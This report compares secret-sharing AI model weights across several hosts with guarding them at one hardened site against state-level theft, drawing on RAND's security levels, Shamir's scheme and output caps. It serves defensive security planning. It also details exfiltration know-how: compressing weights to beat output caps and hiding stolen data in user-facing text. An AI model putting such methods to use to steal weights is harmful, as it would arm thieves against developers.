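# Secret-sharing AI model weights across several hosts or keeping them at one hardened site: which better resists state-level theft

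## The two designs and the attacker they must withstand

Model weights are the numbers learned in training an artificial intelligence (AI) model, which takes a developer months and a great deal of computing power. The trained model is for practical purposes those numbers plus a short description of how to combine them, so anyone who copies the weights can run it without its owner's involvement.

A developer that fears a foreign intelligence service will make that copy can defend the weights in two broad ways. It can keep every copy in one heavily defended facility, a hardened site, and spend everything on that site. Or it can adopt a split design, using a cryptographic method called secret sharing to turn the weights into several pieces, or shares. It gives each share to a different host, a separate organisation with its own facility and machines. No single host then holds the full weights.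 An attacker has to breach k of the n hosts to rebuild them, and the developer picks k, the threshold, when it makes the shares.

The hardened site relies on one team with the whole budget to keep an attacker out of one place, while the split design assumes that an attacker who might break into one host will not break into several. How sound either approach is depends on what the attacker is after and how capable it is.

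### What a thief takes away

RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, estimated that a frontier model (one at or beyond the best of its time) needs terabytes of storage, and expected this to grow. That much data fits on a portable drive, but sending it over a network can take hours. A two-terabyte file, for example, needs about four and a half hours on a one-gigabit-per-second line. RAND says this size helps the defender, because such a large transfer is easier to notice or block than the theft of, say, the model's architecture, which an engineer can memorise.

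Stealing weights is attractive because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and doesn't need the training data or the research. They still need the architecture, which RAND thinks they might infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). These are 2024 prices for 2024 models, but the argument depends only on the gap between the two costs.

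A developer also cannot recall or alter stolen weights, which keep working for as long as the thief has machines to run them on. The monitoring and restrictions the developer applied on its own servers no longer cover the copy. RAND noted that by 2024 developers had already lost control of at least one leading model and arguably two, citing the leaks of a Meta language model in 2023 and of a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks became public, but an intelligence service would have every reason to keep a theft quiet. The national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

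Detecting an intrusion quickly and cleaning up, the usual fallback in computer security, is therefore much less useful here. It helps only if the defenders act before the last of the data has left.

### The state-level attacker

RAND sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the category each level should stop. It drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale was still the common reference in late 2026.

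| Attacker category | Whose operations it covers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones who attack at random | SL1 can likely thwart them |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 can likely thwart most |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can likely thwart them |
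| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | SL4 can likely thwart most |
| OC5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most |

"State-level attacker" here means OC5. The category classifies operations rather than countries, so the same intelligence service counts as OC4 in its routine work and as OC5 when its government makes a particular target a top priority. The weights of a leading AI model could well be such a target.

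An OC5 team can spend years on one target and build tools for it. It also starts with tools from earlier work, so RAND warns against judging a defence by what it would cost to break from scratch. A state that already has the means can spend little on the next attack. RAND lists 38 ways to get at weights. Many of them, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee, placing a candidate in a job, tampering with equipment before delivery or, at the extreme, breaking in with weapons, are not hacking in the usual sense. RAND judged eight of the 38 likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states. To give a sense of scale, it cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Most of its analysis assumes a foreign state that wants to take the weights in secret, and RAND notes that a developer has a much harder problem if its own government uses its power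 against companies at home.

The last row of the table is deliberately worded more weakly than the others. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts also disagreed most at this end of the scale, with some thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker and others thinking no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

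The choice between the two designs matters if a well-run site at SL3 stops an OC5 operation some of the time. If one such site already stops every attacker, splitting the weights is unnecessary. If nothing slows an OC5 operation down, several hosts protect the weights no better than one.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale, according to Faisal's (2026) account of the story, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Brianna Rosen, who formerly worked for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed the description and said RAND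 had conducted the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

Anthropic's objection is fair as far as it goes, since outsiders can miss controls that a company does not advertise, though they can also miss holes. But it bears only on whether the company is at level 3 or slightly below, and a state-level attacker is two levels above that. In its August 2026 risk report, as the security blog ai.rud.is explains in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic aims its protections at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It treats sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as out of scope. The company had already conceded that neither it nor any other frontier developer meets the standard needed to defend against those attackers.

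The same appendix lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth and a rule that two people must approve access. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten. It also gave reasons to expect the problem to grow: attackers' means are improving faster than defences, and outright theft becomes more attractive as a company tightens its legitimate channels. A further reason, ai.rud.is reports, is that new computing capacity keeps coming online at different providers, whose security is not equally mature. A developer that runs whole copies of its model at several providers has neither of the two designs, and an attacker needs to breach only the least secure provider to steal the weights.

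The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. Two intrusions that year support this estimate. In April, contractors at data-labelling vendors used a flaw in a data-collection platform to reach an unreleased Anthropic model for about two weeks, though they did not access the weights. In September, CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. Breaking into a company's systems falls short of stealing its model, but these intruders had far fewer resources than an OC5 operation.

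The level-3 figure describes the companies, not any particular model, as EconoTimes notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), so a developer could in principle guard one model much better than its general grade suggests. The companies also stay at that level partly by choice. To improve, Rosen says, they would need to take steps that include cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can access, as Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. These steps could slow the development of new models.

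The leading companies therefore have neither design today, and a developer would have to build either one starting from about level 3. We also cannot assume that the hosts in a split design are well secured. If the companies with the most to lose are at level 3, an outside organisation that agrees to hold a share may well be lower.

### How secret sharing works

A computer stores each weight as a short string of bits, which can be read as a whole number. Secret sharing works on these numbers one at a time, using arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. This example uses far smaller numbers than a real system would. Suppose the clock has 17 positions, 0 to 16, so that 16 + 1 gives 0, and the weight is 9.

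The simplest scheme uses addition. To make three shares, the developer draws two at random, say 14 and 5, and chooses the third so that all of them add up to the weight:

14 + 5 + 7 = 26, and 26 − 17 = 9.

Each host gets one number. Suppose an attacker breaches the first two hosts and reads 14 and 5. Those add up to 2 on the clock, so the weight is 2 plus the third host's number. If that number is 0, the weight is 2; if it is 1, the weight is 3; and so on around the clock, with every possible weight coming up exactly once. The attacker has no reason to prefer any of them, and so knows no more about the weight than before the break-ins.

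This scheme needs every share. If one host loses its disk, the developer loses the model (or at least this copy of it). In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a scheme that lets the developer choose a lower threshold. For 2 of 3 it uses a straight line. The developer hides the weight, 9, as the height of the line at x = 0 and draws the slope at random, say 6. The shares are the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3:

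- Host 1 gets 9 + 6 = 15.
- Host 2 gets 9 + 12 = 21, which is 4 on the clock.
- Host 3 gets 9 + 18 = 27, which is 10 on the clock.

Two points determine a line, so the shares from any two hosts are enough to recover the weight. For example, host 1's share is 15 and host 2's is 4. The line's height therefore changes by −11 between x = 1 and x = 2, which is 6 on the 17-number clock. Moving back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 15 − 6 = 9, which is the weight.

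One point does not determine a line, so an attacker who holds only the share of 15 will find that every candidate weight fits it. A weight of 9 fits with a slope of 6, a weight of 10 with a slope of 5, and a weight of 0 with a slope of 15. For each candidate weight, exactly one slope produces the share, and the developer drew the slope so that all 17 possible values were equally likely. The chance of seeing a 15 is therefore 1 in 17 whatever the weight is, so the share gives the attacker no evidence about the weight.

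The same argument covers any threshold k. The developer replaces the line with a random curve, a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to fix. Given k − 1 shares and any candidate weight, exactly one such curve runs through them all, so all candidates remain as likely as they were. (The clock needs a prime number of positions, or a similar structure in which division works, and more positions than there are hosts.)

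This secrecy is stronger than what encryption usually offers. Most ciphers are secure because nobody knows a fast enough way to break them, and that can change. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Better mathematics wouldn't help an attacker who has too few Shamir shares, because those shares contain no information about the values of the weights. The guarantee depends on good randomness and covers only those values. The hosts still rely on ordinary encryption when they send shares to one another, and anyone who sees a share can tell from its length how big the model is.

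Each share is also as large as the model itself. Three shares of a two-terabyte model take up six terabytes, two at each host, which is cheap to store.

### Shares and shards

Secret sharing is easy to confuse with sharding, which AI companies do every day. A frontier model is too big for the memory of one chip, so engineers put some layers on one group of chips and some on another. A developer could put these groups in different buildings, under different organisations, and truthfully say that no host has the whole model.

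Each host would hold real weights, though. Suppose a model has 80 layers, spread evenly over four hosts. An attacker who breaches one host gets 20 working layers, a quarter of the model, and probably a good idea of the architecture. A second breach gives the attacker half the model. With three quarters, the attacker may be able to train replacements for the missing layers at well below the cost of training the original, and so might not need the fourth host. Under a 4-of-4 secret-sharing scheme, an attacker who breached three hosts would get only random numbers.

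Sharding makes theft somewhat harder, but even one stolen shard gives the thief part of the weights. The case for a split design depends on the thief getting nothing without a threshold number of shares.

### Weights in storage, in use and in training

Secret sharing is a complete solution only for weights in storage, such as a backup or a finished model that nobody is running, because the shares stay on disks and no one needs to combine them.

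Protecting a model in use is a different problem. To produce each token, processors multiply long lists of numbers by each layer's weights, and an ordinary chip needs the actual weights in its memory to do so. Two techniques try to get around this requirement.

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets the hosts compute on their shares without ever rebuilding the secret. Addition is easy because each host can add its share of one number to its share of another, and the results are shares of the sum. To multiply two secret numbers, the hosts have to exchange messages. Running a model consists largely of multiplication, so MPC is slow and requires a lot of network traffic at this scale.

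A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. The chip encrypts that area's memory and is meant to keep the contents secret even from the people who operate the machine. It can also produce a signed statement of which program it is running, so that the owner of the weights releases the decryption key only to software it has approved. RAND, which uses the wider term "confidential computing", found overwhelming agreement among its experts that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production. Used alone, a trusted execution environment leaves the whole model in one place, so an attacker who defeats the chip gets all of it. Because it does not split the weights, a developer can add it to either design.

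Weights are even harder to protect during training, because they change at every step. The training system also keeps other large sets of numbers alongside them and saves snapshots at intervals. A snapshot from the last weeks of training is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. To split the weights from the start, a developer would have to train under MPC. Otherwise, it trains the whole model in one place and splits the weights afterwards, which leaves the training site as a single target throughout training.

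RAND names five environments in which a developer must protect its weights: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and copies that customers run on their own premises. Machines use the weights in all five, so a design that protects only stored copies leaves most of the problem unsolved. RAND also warns that one additional, less secure copy can undo an otherwise thorough defence. In a split design, any machine that reassembles the weights holds such a copy, unless that machine is itself defended as a hardened site.

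### The test

This report compares the two designs by how likely a state-level attacker is to obtain a usable copy of the weights while the model is still worth stealing.

A usable copy is one that the attacker can run, perhaps after some repair. An attacker who breaches one host in a 2-of-3 design does not yet have a usable copy, because rebuilding the weights takes two shares. But an attacker who steals the weights from a hardened site has one, even if the guards notice the theft an hour later.

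The length of the period matters because the attacker can try more than once. If, for illustration, each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 41 per cent of the time. Time also affects the two designs differently. With secret sharing, an attacker who steals one share this year may come back for a second next year, unless the hosts have meanwhile refreshed the shares, replacing them with new ones that do not combine with the old. The weights need protection only until the developer publishes them, or until better models are so easy to get that nobody would bother to steal this one.

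The test leaves out other risks that matter to developers, such as losing the model altogether, tampering, and imitation. Anyone who can query a model at length can train another on its answers, and neither design prevents this.

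## The case for one hardened site

Weights are easier to confine than almost anything else a rival state wants from an AI company, because they are a single digital object and the developer decides which machines hold it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's 2024 framework to the techniques behind AI models. Those techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, whereas a developer can centralise weights on secured servers.

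The argument for a hardened site builds on this difference. A developer that can choose where to keep the weights should keep them in one place and remove everything there that an attacker could use.

The main published plans for stopping state-level attackers concentrate their defences in this way. RAND's benchmarks list measures for each of its five security levels. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 to work out how AI companies could reach level 5, followed with a draft standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the document states that this does not imply endorsement of all its contents.

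RAND's benchmarks, the standard and the summary of the 2026 report on insights don't discuss secret sharing of weights. Nor does a talk by the Task Force's co-lead, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, or an essay by Nevo, the first author of the 2024 RAND report, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The closest measure is the standard's rule that two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing it with "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms", in which each person holds only part of a secret. This divides the authority to use the weights but leaves the weights whole. These works make a case for hardening, but they don't compare it with a split design, so we can't read the omission as a judgement against one.

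### Few copies and little to attack

Under RAND's security level 3, the developer keeps weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, on machines used for nothing else. Researchers cannot make their own copies, and each authorised copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Thiergart and colleagues put the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside a single facility.

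Both plans still allow complete copies at several such places. The hardened site is stricter because it keeps every copy in one facility. This addresses RAND's warning that one poorly secured copy undoes the protection of all the others.

The next step is to shrink the attack surface, meaning all the software, connections and equipment through which someone could get in. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and that finding a particular bug is a detail. Flaws are common enough to support his view. Researchers and vendors reported almost 30,000 critical software flaws in a decade, and OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting internet traffic, had 21 high-severity flaws in nine years. Installing updates fixes the flaws that the vendor knows about, but a state-level attacker will have others, and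 removing a program eliminates those too.

Most of the level 4 measures remove hardware or functions. Staff take out cameras, speakers and wireless parts and seal the USB ports. Requests from outside pass through specialised chips that cannot run arbitrary programs and accept only a few simple commands, such as running the model on a piece of text. In the SL5 standard, the enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can write or try out programs inside it.

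The commands a site allows can themselves expose the weights. RAND points out that an engineer can extract the whole model by repeatedly calling even a function that returns only one weight at a time. A function that lets a researcher score the model's answers by any formula they like carries the same risk. RAND would instead limit most users to sending and receiving text, and let trusted researchers adjust the model through two narrow functions whose inputs and outputs the security team has checked.

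Thiergart concluded that more complex systems have more attack surface, so reaching level 5 requires radical simplification. This counts against a split design, because every extra host adds its own building, administrators and software, and hosts that compute jointly must also exchange a lot of data over the network.

### Isolation and confidential computing

One of RAND's two options for storing weights at level 5 is to keep them on a completely isolated network. Several people must approve anything that leaves, including disks and paper, and removals should be rare. Armed guards protect the area, nobody works there alone, and staff inspect the equipment about once a week for drill holes and swapped cables. RAND expects developers to use such a site for training models and for research that needs direct access to the weights.

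The other option is for models in service, which have to answer outside requests. RAND proposes keeping the model in a larger version of a hardware security module, the tamper-resistant box in which organisations keep their most valuable cryptographic keys. The box could run and fine-tune the model, but its hardware could not release the weights to anyone, whatever their rank. RAND thought this far more robust than anything else in its report, but knew of no working example. A large service would also need many boxes, each containing a whole model.

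The trusted execution environment is the closest existing technology, and RAND adds it at level 4 under three conditions: it must resist physical tampering, the key that decrypts the weights must never leave it, and it must run only audited code that returns nothing but the model's answer. Anthropic has since published a paper with the security firm Pattern Labs on running models this way, which covers protecting both the model and users' data. But the chips still fall short. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell processors rely on the host computer's main processor for part of their isolation, and that commercial vendors do not promise protection against physical attack.

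All these measures, unlike secret sharing on its own, protect weights while machines are training or running the model.

However, isolation limits how a company can use its models. The SL5 standard covers training and internal use, and is meant mainly for a laboratory that is automating its own AI research and has no publicly accessible systems. Thiergart had left open in 2025 whether a developer at level 5 could still run models for users at all. A company that depends on millions of paying customers may therefore have to keep its best model at the hardened site and sell a lesser one.

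### Several independent layers

At a well-designed single site, an attacker has to defeat several layers of security, contrary to the common complaint that they only have to win once. RAND calls for two independent security layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold even after every other layer had failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, they treat the whole system as having failed.

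An attacker must defeat several layers of defence at a hardened site, much as it must breach several hosts to collect enough shares. Suppose, for illustration, that a state-level attacker has an even chance of defeating each layer it reaches. It would get through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four about 6 per cent, and eight about 0.4 per cent.

Layers may even have one advantage over separate hosts, because the developer can make each layer a different kind of obstacle. Guards, an isolated network, a limit on outgoing data and an encrypted processor have little in common, so an attack that works on one is unlikely to work on the rest. Thiergart and colleagues apply this idea to the links between buildings, where data must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers. Separate hosts holding shares, by contrast, may all have bought the same products.

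The weakness is that all the layers belong to one organisation. They share a building and the managers who approve them, and several may share maintenance staff. If there were a 5 per cent chance that one corrupt senior administrator could switch off all eight, the attacker's overall chance of success would be about 5.4 per cent instead of 0.4, and a ninth layer would hardly reduce it.

Security layers also work only against attackers who have to pass through them. RAND warns that efforts to stop unauthorised code do not make up for gaps in physical security or staff vetting. A bribed engineer who works inside the isolated network is already past several layers. If the weights are secret-shared, an attacker has to obtain the threshold number of shares whichever route they take.

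### Output caps

Because a model takes up terabytes, a site can also protect it by capping how much data can leave, preferably with hardware such as a cable that cannot carry more. Unlike alarms and guards, a cap slows a theft even if nobody notices it, which is why Thiergart and colleagues treat it as the fallback if every other control fails.

RAND suggests that at level 4 the total output over all connections each year should stay below a set share of the weights' size, such as 5 per cent. For a 1-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 12,700 bits per second, which is slower than a home modem of the mid-1990s. An attacker who captured the entire allowance would need 20 years to take a model of any size, because the cap grows with the model.

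The isolated network at level 5 limits output of every kind to a total of 50 gigabytes a month. At that rate, stealing the same 1-terabyte model would take 20 months. Oddly, this limit is twelve times looser than the level 4 one, and the two are equal only for a 12-terabyte model. But supervision is much closer at level 5. Several people review whatever leaves, and each disk that carries it may hold at most a hundredth of the weights. For the 1-terabyte model that is 10 gigabytes, so a thief would have to get 100 disks past the reviewers.

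### What compression does to the caps

A thief doesn't need every digit of every weight. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits and often run models with 4, losing little quality. They can't go much lower because the compressed model has to run efficiently. A thief can compress the weights further, accepting a damaged copy and repairing it after the theft.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests how far a thief could compress a model's weights before smuggling them out. The method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a short codebook of typical patterns. It then does the same with the remaining errors, up to four times. The thief smuggles out the codebooks and the list of entries, rebuilds approximate weights, and briefly trains the model on ordinary text to recover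 performance lost in compression. For the smaller of the two main test models, this training used a billion tokens, around 0.01 per cent of the model's original training data.

The table applies their results to a 1-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per weight. The scores are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25. The times assume that the thief captures the entire allowance.

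| Bits kept per weight | Model tested | MMLU score, original → repaired copy | Time at 5% a year | Time at 50 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (no compression) | – | no loss | 20 years | 20 months |
| 3.01 | 7 billion weights | 70.5 → 65.5 | 3.8 years | 3.8 months |
| 2.03 | 1.5 billion weights | 56.5 → 55.5 | 2.5 years | 2.5 months |
| 1.5 | 7 billion weights | 70.5 → 48.5 | 1.9 years | 1.9 months |
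| 1.15 | 1.5 billion weights | 56.5 → 54.9 | 17 months | 6 weeks |
| 0.58 | 1.5 billion weights | 56.5 → 48.4 | 9 months | 3 weeks |
| 0.1 | 70 billion weights | not tested | 6–7 weeks | 4 days |

The best result was at 1.15 bits, which Brown and colleagues describe as 16-fold compression (14-fold is closer). The small model lost only 1.6 points, and this compression would cut 20 years to 17 months. The larger model lost 22 points at about 11-fold compression. A state would not skimp on repair training, but the larger model got only 50 million tokens of it, a twentieth of what the small one had, so we can't tell whether its loss came from the model itself or from too little repair.

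The claim of 100-fold compression or more has weaker support. For the 70-billion-weight model, the researchers found that the compressed weights were very close to the originals even at 0.1 bits, but they did not check whether the model still worked. The models whose performance they did check are all tiny compared with a frontier model. It seems prudent for a defender to assume that 14-fold compression works and to regard 160-fold as possible.

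RAND partly anticipated this. It advised developers to set caps as if the model were at least ten times smaller, and preferably more, because 4-bit copies work well and a quarter of some models might be enough to be dangerous. With a tenfold discount, the level 4 cap for our model falls to 5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, a thief would need about 14 years to steal a copy compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, or 15 months for one compressed to 0.1.

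If the cap lets out a fraction *f* of the weights' stored size each year, and the thief can compress them *r*-fold, the theft takes 1/(*f* × *r*) years. For the theft to take at least three years, *f* must be no more than about 2.4 per cent with 14-fold compression, or about 0.2 per cent with 160-fold compression. For a 1-terabyte model, 0.2 per cent is 2 gigabytes a year.

Compression matters even more for the disks in the isolated network. At 1.15 bits the model fits on eight of them instead of 100, and at 0.1 bits it fits on one. Against the strongest compression, then, the monthly limit is almost worthless, and the site depends on its reviewers to recognise what is on the disk. (A secret share is a list of random numbers without patterns, so this method would gain almost nothing on it. At most a thief could try dropping the last digits.)

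Brown and colleagues also tried training a model so that its weights compress badly, but this raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10 per cent. They also tried regularly scrambling the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. This resembles refreshing secret shares but is much weaker, because an attacker can easily realign a scrambled layer, although realigning a whole model proved harder.

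### Where a cap fits and where it doesn't

The times in the table are worst cases, because legitimate output also uses up the allowance. If the site's traffic fills the cap and inspectors check its format, the thief has to hide data inside ordinary answers. Brown and colleagues estimate that text can conceal about a tenth of its volume. At that rate, the theft listed at 17 months would take about 14 years.

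But the allowance is small for legitimate users too. They assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes, so a cap of 50 gigabytes a year is enough for about 4,600 people. Compressing the text would let the cap serve several times as many, but they also assume that a popular service has 100 million daily users, who would receive three terabytes of text a day. A cap high enough for that service could not also be small compared with a 1-terabyte model.

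When a service sends a model's text to users, compression can decide whether a theft of the weights succeeds. Brown and colleagues estimate how long it would take to steal a 3.6-terabyte model, assuming that the attacker is already inside the server, controls 200,000 user accounts, hides data in a tenth of the text those accounts receive, and runs a 0.1 per cent risk of discovery each day. Without compression, the theft would take about 6,000 days, and the attacker would almost certainly be caught first. With 32-fold compression, it would take 188 days, and the attacker would have an 83 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. These inputs are guesses, and the team calls 32-fold compression extreme and reports only that the model keeps some of its performance.

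This helps to explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output caps. Some called them an extremely useful tool that need not hinder anyone's work, while others thought them both ineffective and crippling. A cap suits a site where a few thousand researchers, or AI systems doing research, read short results, but not a public chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues write that the method assumes the model is much larger than the output the site needs to send, and that developers need other controls where this isn't true. They list the right thresholds among their open questions.

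### Hardened sites that fell

The obvious objection is that states have broken into sites that were supposed to be very secure. The best-known example is Natanz, the Iranian uranium enrichment plant, where the Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. RAND cites a Yahoo News report that the attackers set up several front companies to get a single mechanic inside, and that the mechanic brought in the code on a USB device. The attackers had also attacked five of the plant's vendors beforehand.

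American agencies have had losses too. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools from the National Security Agency, and the public still doesn't know how the group got them. The following year WikiLeaks published CIA tools taken by an insider. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of taking them from an isolated internal network. The agency's review found that employees shared administrator passwords and that nothing effective stopped them from using removable drives. The agency could say only that it had lost between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data.

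In 2023 attackers whom Microsoft traced to China obtained one of the company's signing keys. RAND recounts that they used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in, and read the email accounts of dozens of organisations. A US government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the attackers got the key.

Defenders of the hardened site can answer that two of these operations were easier than stealing a model. At Natanz the attackers had to get a small program in but didn't need to take anything out. Microsoft's key was so small that no output cap would have prevented its theft. A thief who wants model weights has to move many gigabytes, even after compression, through cabling that limits output.

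The CIA case is harder to explain away, because the quantity of data taken may have been larger than several frontier models. Defenders of a single site can fairly reply that the agency had left out basic precautions. RAND's level 5 measures would have required several approvals for every disk that left the network, and two people present whenever anyone touched the system. But almost any site looks negligent after a breach, and the CIA had more reason and more expertise than most to follow the rules. It seems to have neglected them because they were inconvenient for the people doing the work. An AI company racing its competitors will face the same temptation every day, for years. RAND recommends giving the security team a veto over other departments and forbidding exceptions even when the system is down, but no leading AI company has yet shown that it can operate under those rules.

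We also can't work out a failure rate from such cases, because site operators rarely disclose the attacks they repel and may not know about a quiet theft.

### Whether anyone can build one yet

In 2024 RAND judged level 5 to be out of reach. It thought nobody could use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. But it limited its list to measures that need development work, leaving out any that depend on new research or may prove impossible.

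Developers have since gained a plan in the 2026 standard, which concentrates on what takes longest: secure buildings, chips with the right protections, and vetted staff. Manufacturers need years to add security features to a chip, so developers have to ask for them while it is still being designed. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the team behind the standard is now prototyping mock level 5 data centres with leading AI companies.

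However, Nevo writes that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. He proposes that the US government first pay for small pilot sites that can run models but not train them, and then for full-scale ones costing tens of billions of dollars. He doubts such a data centre will be built without government support. Thiergart and colleagues are themselves unsure whether a private company can vet its employees well enough, or whether any encrypted long-distance link would withstand an attack by a state.

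Level 5 security may also come too late. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's web page on the project, warns that on the present course level 5 will probably arrive after AI systems have begun to automate AI research, which is when the Task Force expects the weights to be most worth stealing. Until level 5 arrives, a developer that chooses a hardened site will get one at level 3 or perhaps 4, with two or four independent layers instead of the eight the plan calls for.

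## The case for splitting the weights

Supporters of a split design assume that a state-level attacker will sometimes get into any site that a developer can build today. They therefore try to split the weights so that breaching a host doesn't give the attacker the model, rather than make each host strong enough to stop a state.

### An idea made for keys

Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently published secret-sharing schemes in 1979 to protect cryptographic keys, the short numbers that unlock encrypted data. Shamir thought a key was most secure in one well-guarded place, but a single accident there could destroy it, and extra copies would give thieves more places to look. Secret sharing avoids this trade-off. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three of the five shares recover the key, so the owner can lose two, and a thief who steals two learns nothing about the key. Blakley thought a scheme should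 also survive betrayal by one of the key's guards.

Secret sharing clearly keeps the weights more secret than storing several whole copies does. Supporters of a split design need to show more than this, because a developer who chose a single hardened site instead would have only one copy to protect.

Cryptographers now call the wider principle distributed trust, in which a system stays secure as long as enough of the parties running it are honest and unbreached. Emma Dauterman, Raluca Ada Popa and two colleagues pointed out in *Reflections on Trusting Distributed Trust* (2022) that an organisation that sets up all the servers itself is still a single party, so whoever breaches it may get all of them. A developer would therefore need outside hosts with their own administrators, rather than just three data centres of its own.

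OpenMined, an open-source community that began in 2017, applied secret sharing to AI models. Its tutorials show how to divide a neural network into shares held by several owners, so that no owner can use the model unless the others agree. The aim was to give the owners joint control and to keep data private.

These papers provide the tools for a split design, but none of them addresses a foreign state stealing the weights of a frontier model. RAND and the SL5 Task Force address that threat but don't discuss secret-sharing the weights, so the case for splitting them has to combine the two bodies of work.

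### What splitting changes for the attacker

The basic claim is that breaching one host or recruiting one employee gives an attacker nothing. In a 2-of-3 design, an engineer who copies every disk at one host gets only random numbers. At a hardened site, one corrupt senior administrator might be able to switch off every layer of defence. If the hosts are in different countries, a court order or an armed raid in one of them also yields only one share.

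Splitting the weights protects them only if no one person can get the shares by asking for them. If an employee of the developer can have every host return its share by sending a routine request, a state can steal the model by bribing that employee. The hosts must be able to refuse such requests and must confirm each one with several people. The developer also needs a trustworthy machine to make the shares, because that machine holds the whole model.

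Supporters also argue that an attacker has to run several operations and stay hidden in all of them. If, for illustration, an attacker has a 70 per cent chance of copying one host's share unnoticed, it has a 49 per cent chance at two hosts and 34 per cent at three. This assumes that the hosts' chances of noticing are independent, which may well be false.

Finally, discovering a theft late is still useful when the weights are split. If the thief has taken one complete share and needs two, the hosts can replace all the shares, which makes the stolen one worthless, and then look for the intruder.

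But the hosts have to notice the theft, and the Microsoft and Shadow Brokers cases suggest that this may take years. The argument for splitting the weights is therefore stronger if the hosts replace the shares on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a breach.

### An attacker who moves between hosts

In 1991 Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung described an attacker that behaves like a virus spreading through a network, turning up in one machine after administrators remove it from another. *Efficient Dynamic-Resharing "Verifiable Secret Sharing" Against Mobile Adversary* (Alon, Galil and Yung, 1995) defines this attacker as one that may eventually control every shareholder, but only a limited number in any one period.

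Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues pointed out in *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995) that ordinary secret sharing is secure only if the attacker breaches fewer than *k* hosts during the whole life of the secret. It therefore does not stop an attacker who breaches *k* hosts one after another.

Shamir had already noticed that the owner could stop an attacker from collecting shares over time by drawing a new curve through the same secret. But doing this directly requires the secret, so some machine would have to hold the complete weights each time. Herzberg and colleagues' method lets the hosts draw the new curve together without reconstructing the weights.

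The earlier 2-of-3 example shows how this refresh works. The weight is 9, the clock has 17 positions, and the three hosts hold 15, 4 and 10.

1. Each host draws a line that has height 0 at x = 0 and a random slope. The heights of this line at x = 1, 2 and 3 are shares of zero.
2. Each host keeps the height that belongs to itself and sends the other two to their hosts.
3. Each host adds the three heights it now has to its old share.
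4. Each host deletes its old share and everything it used to make the new one.

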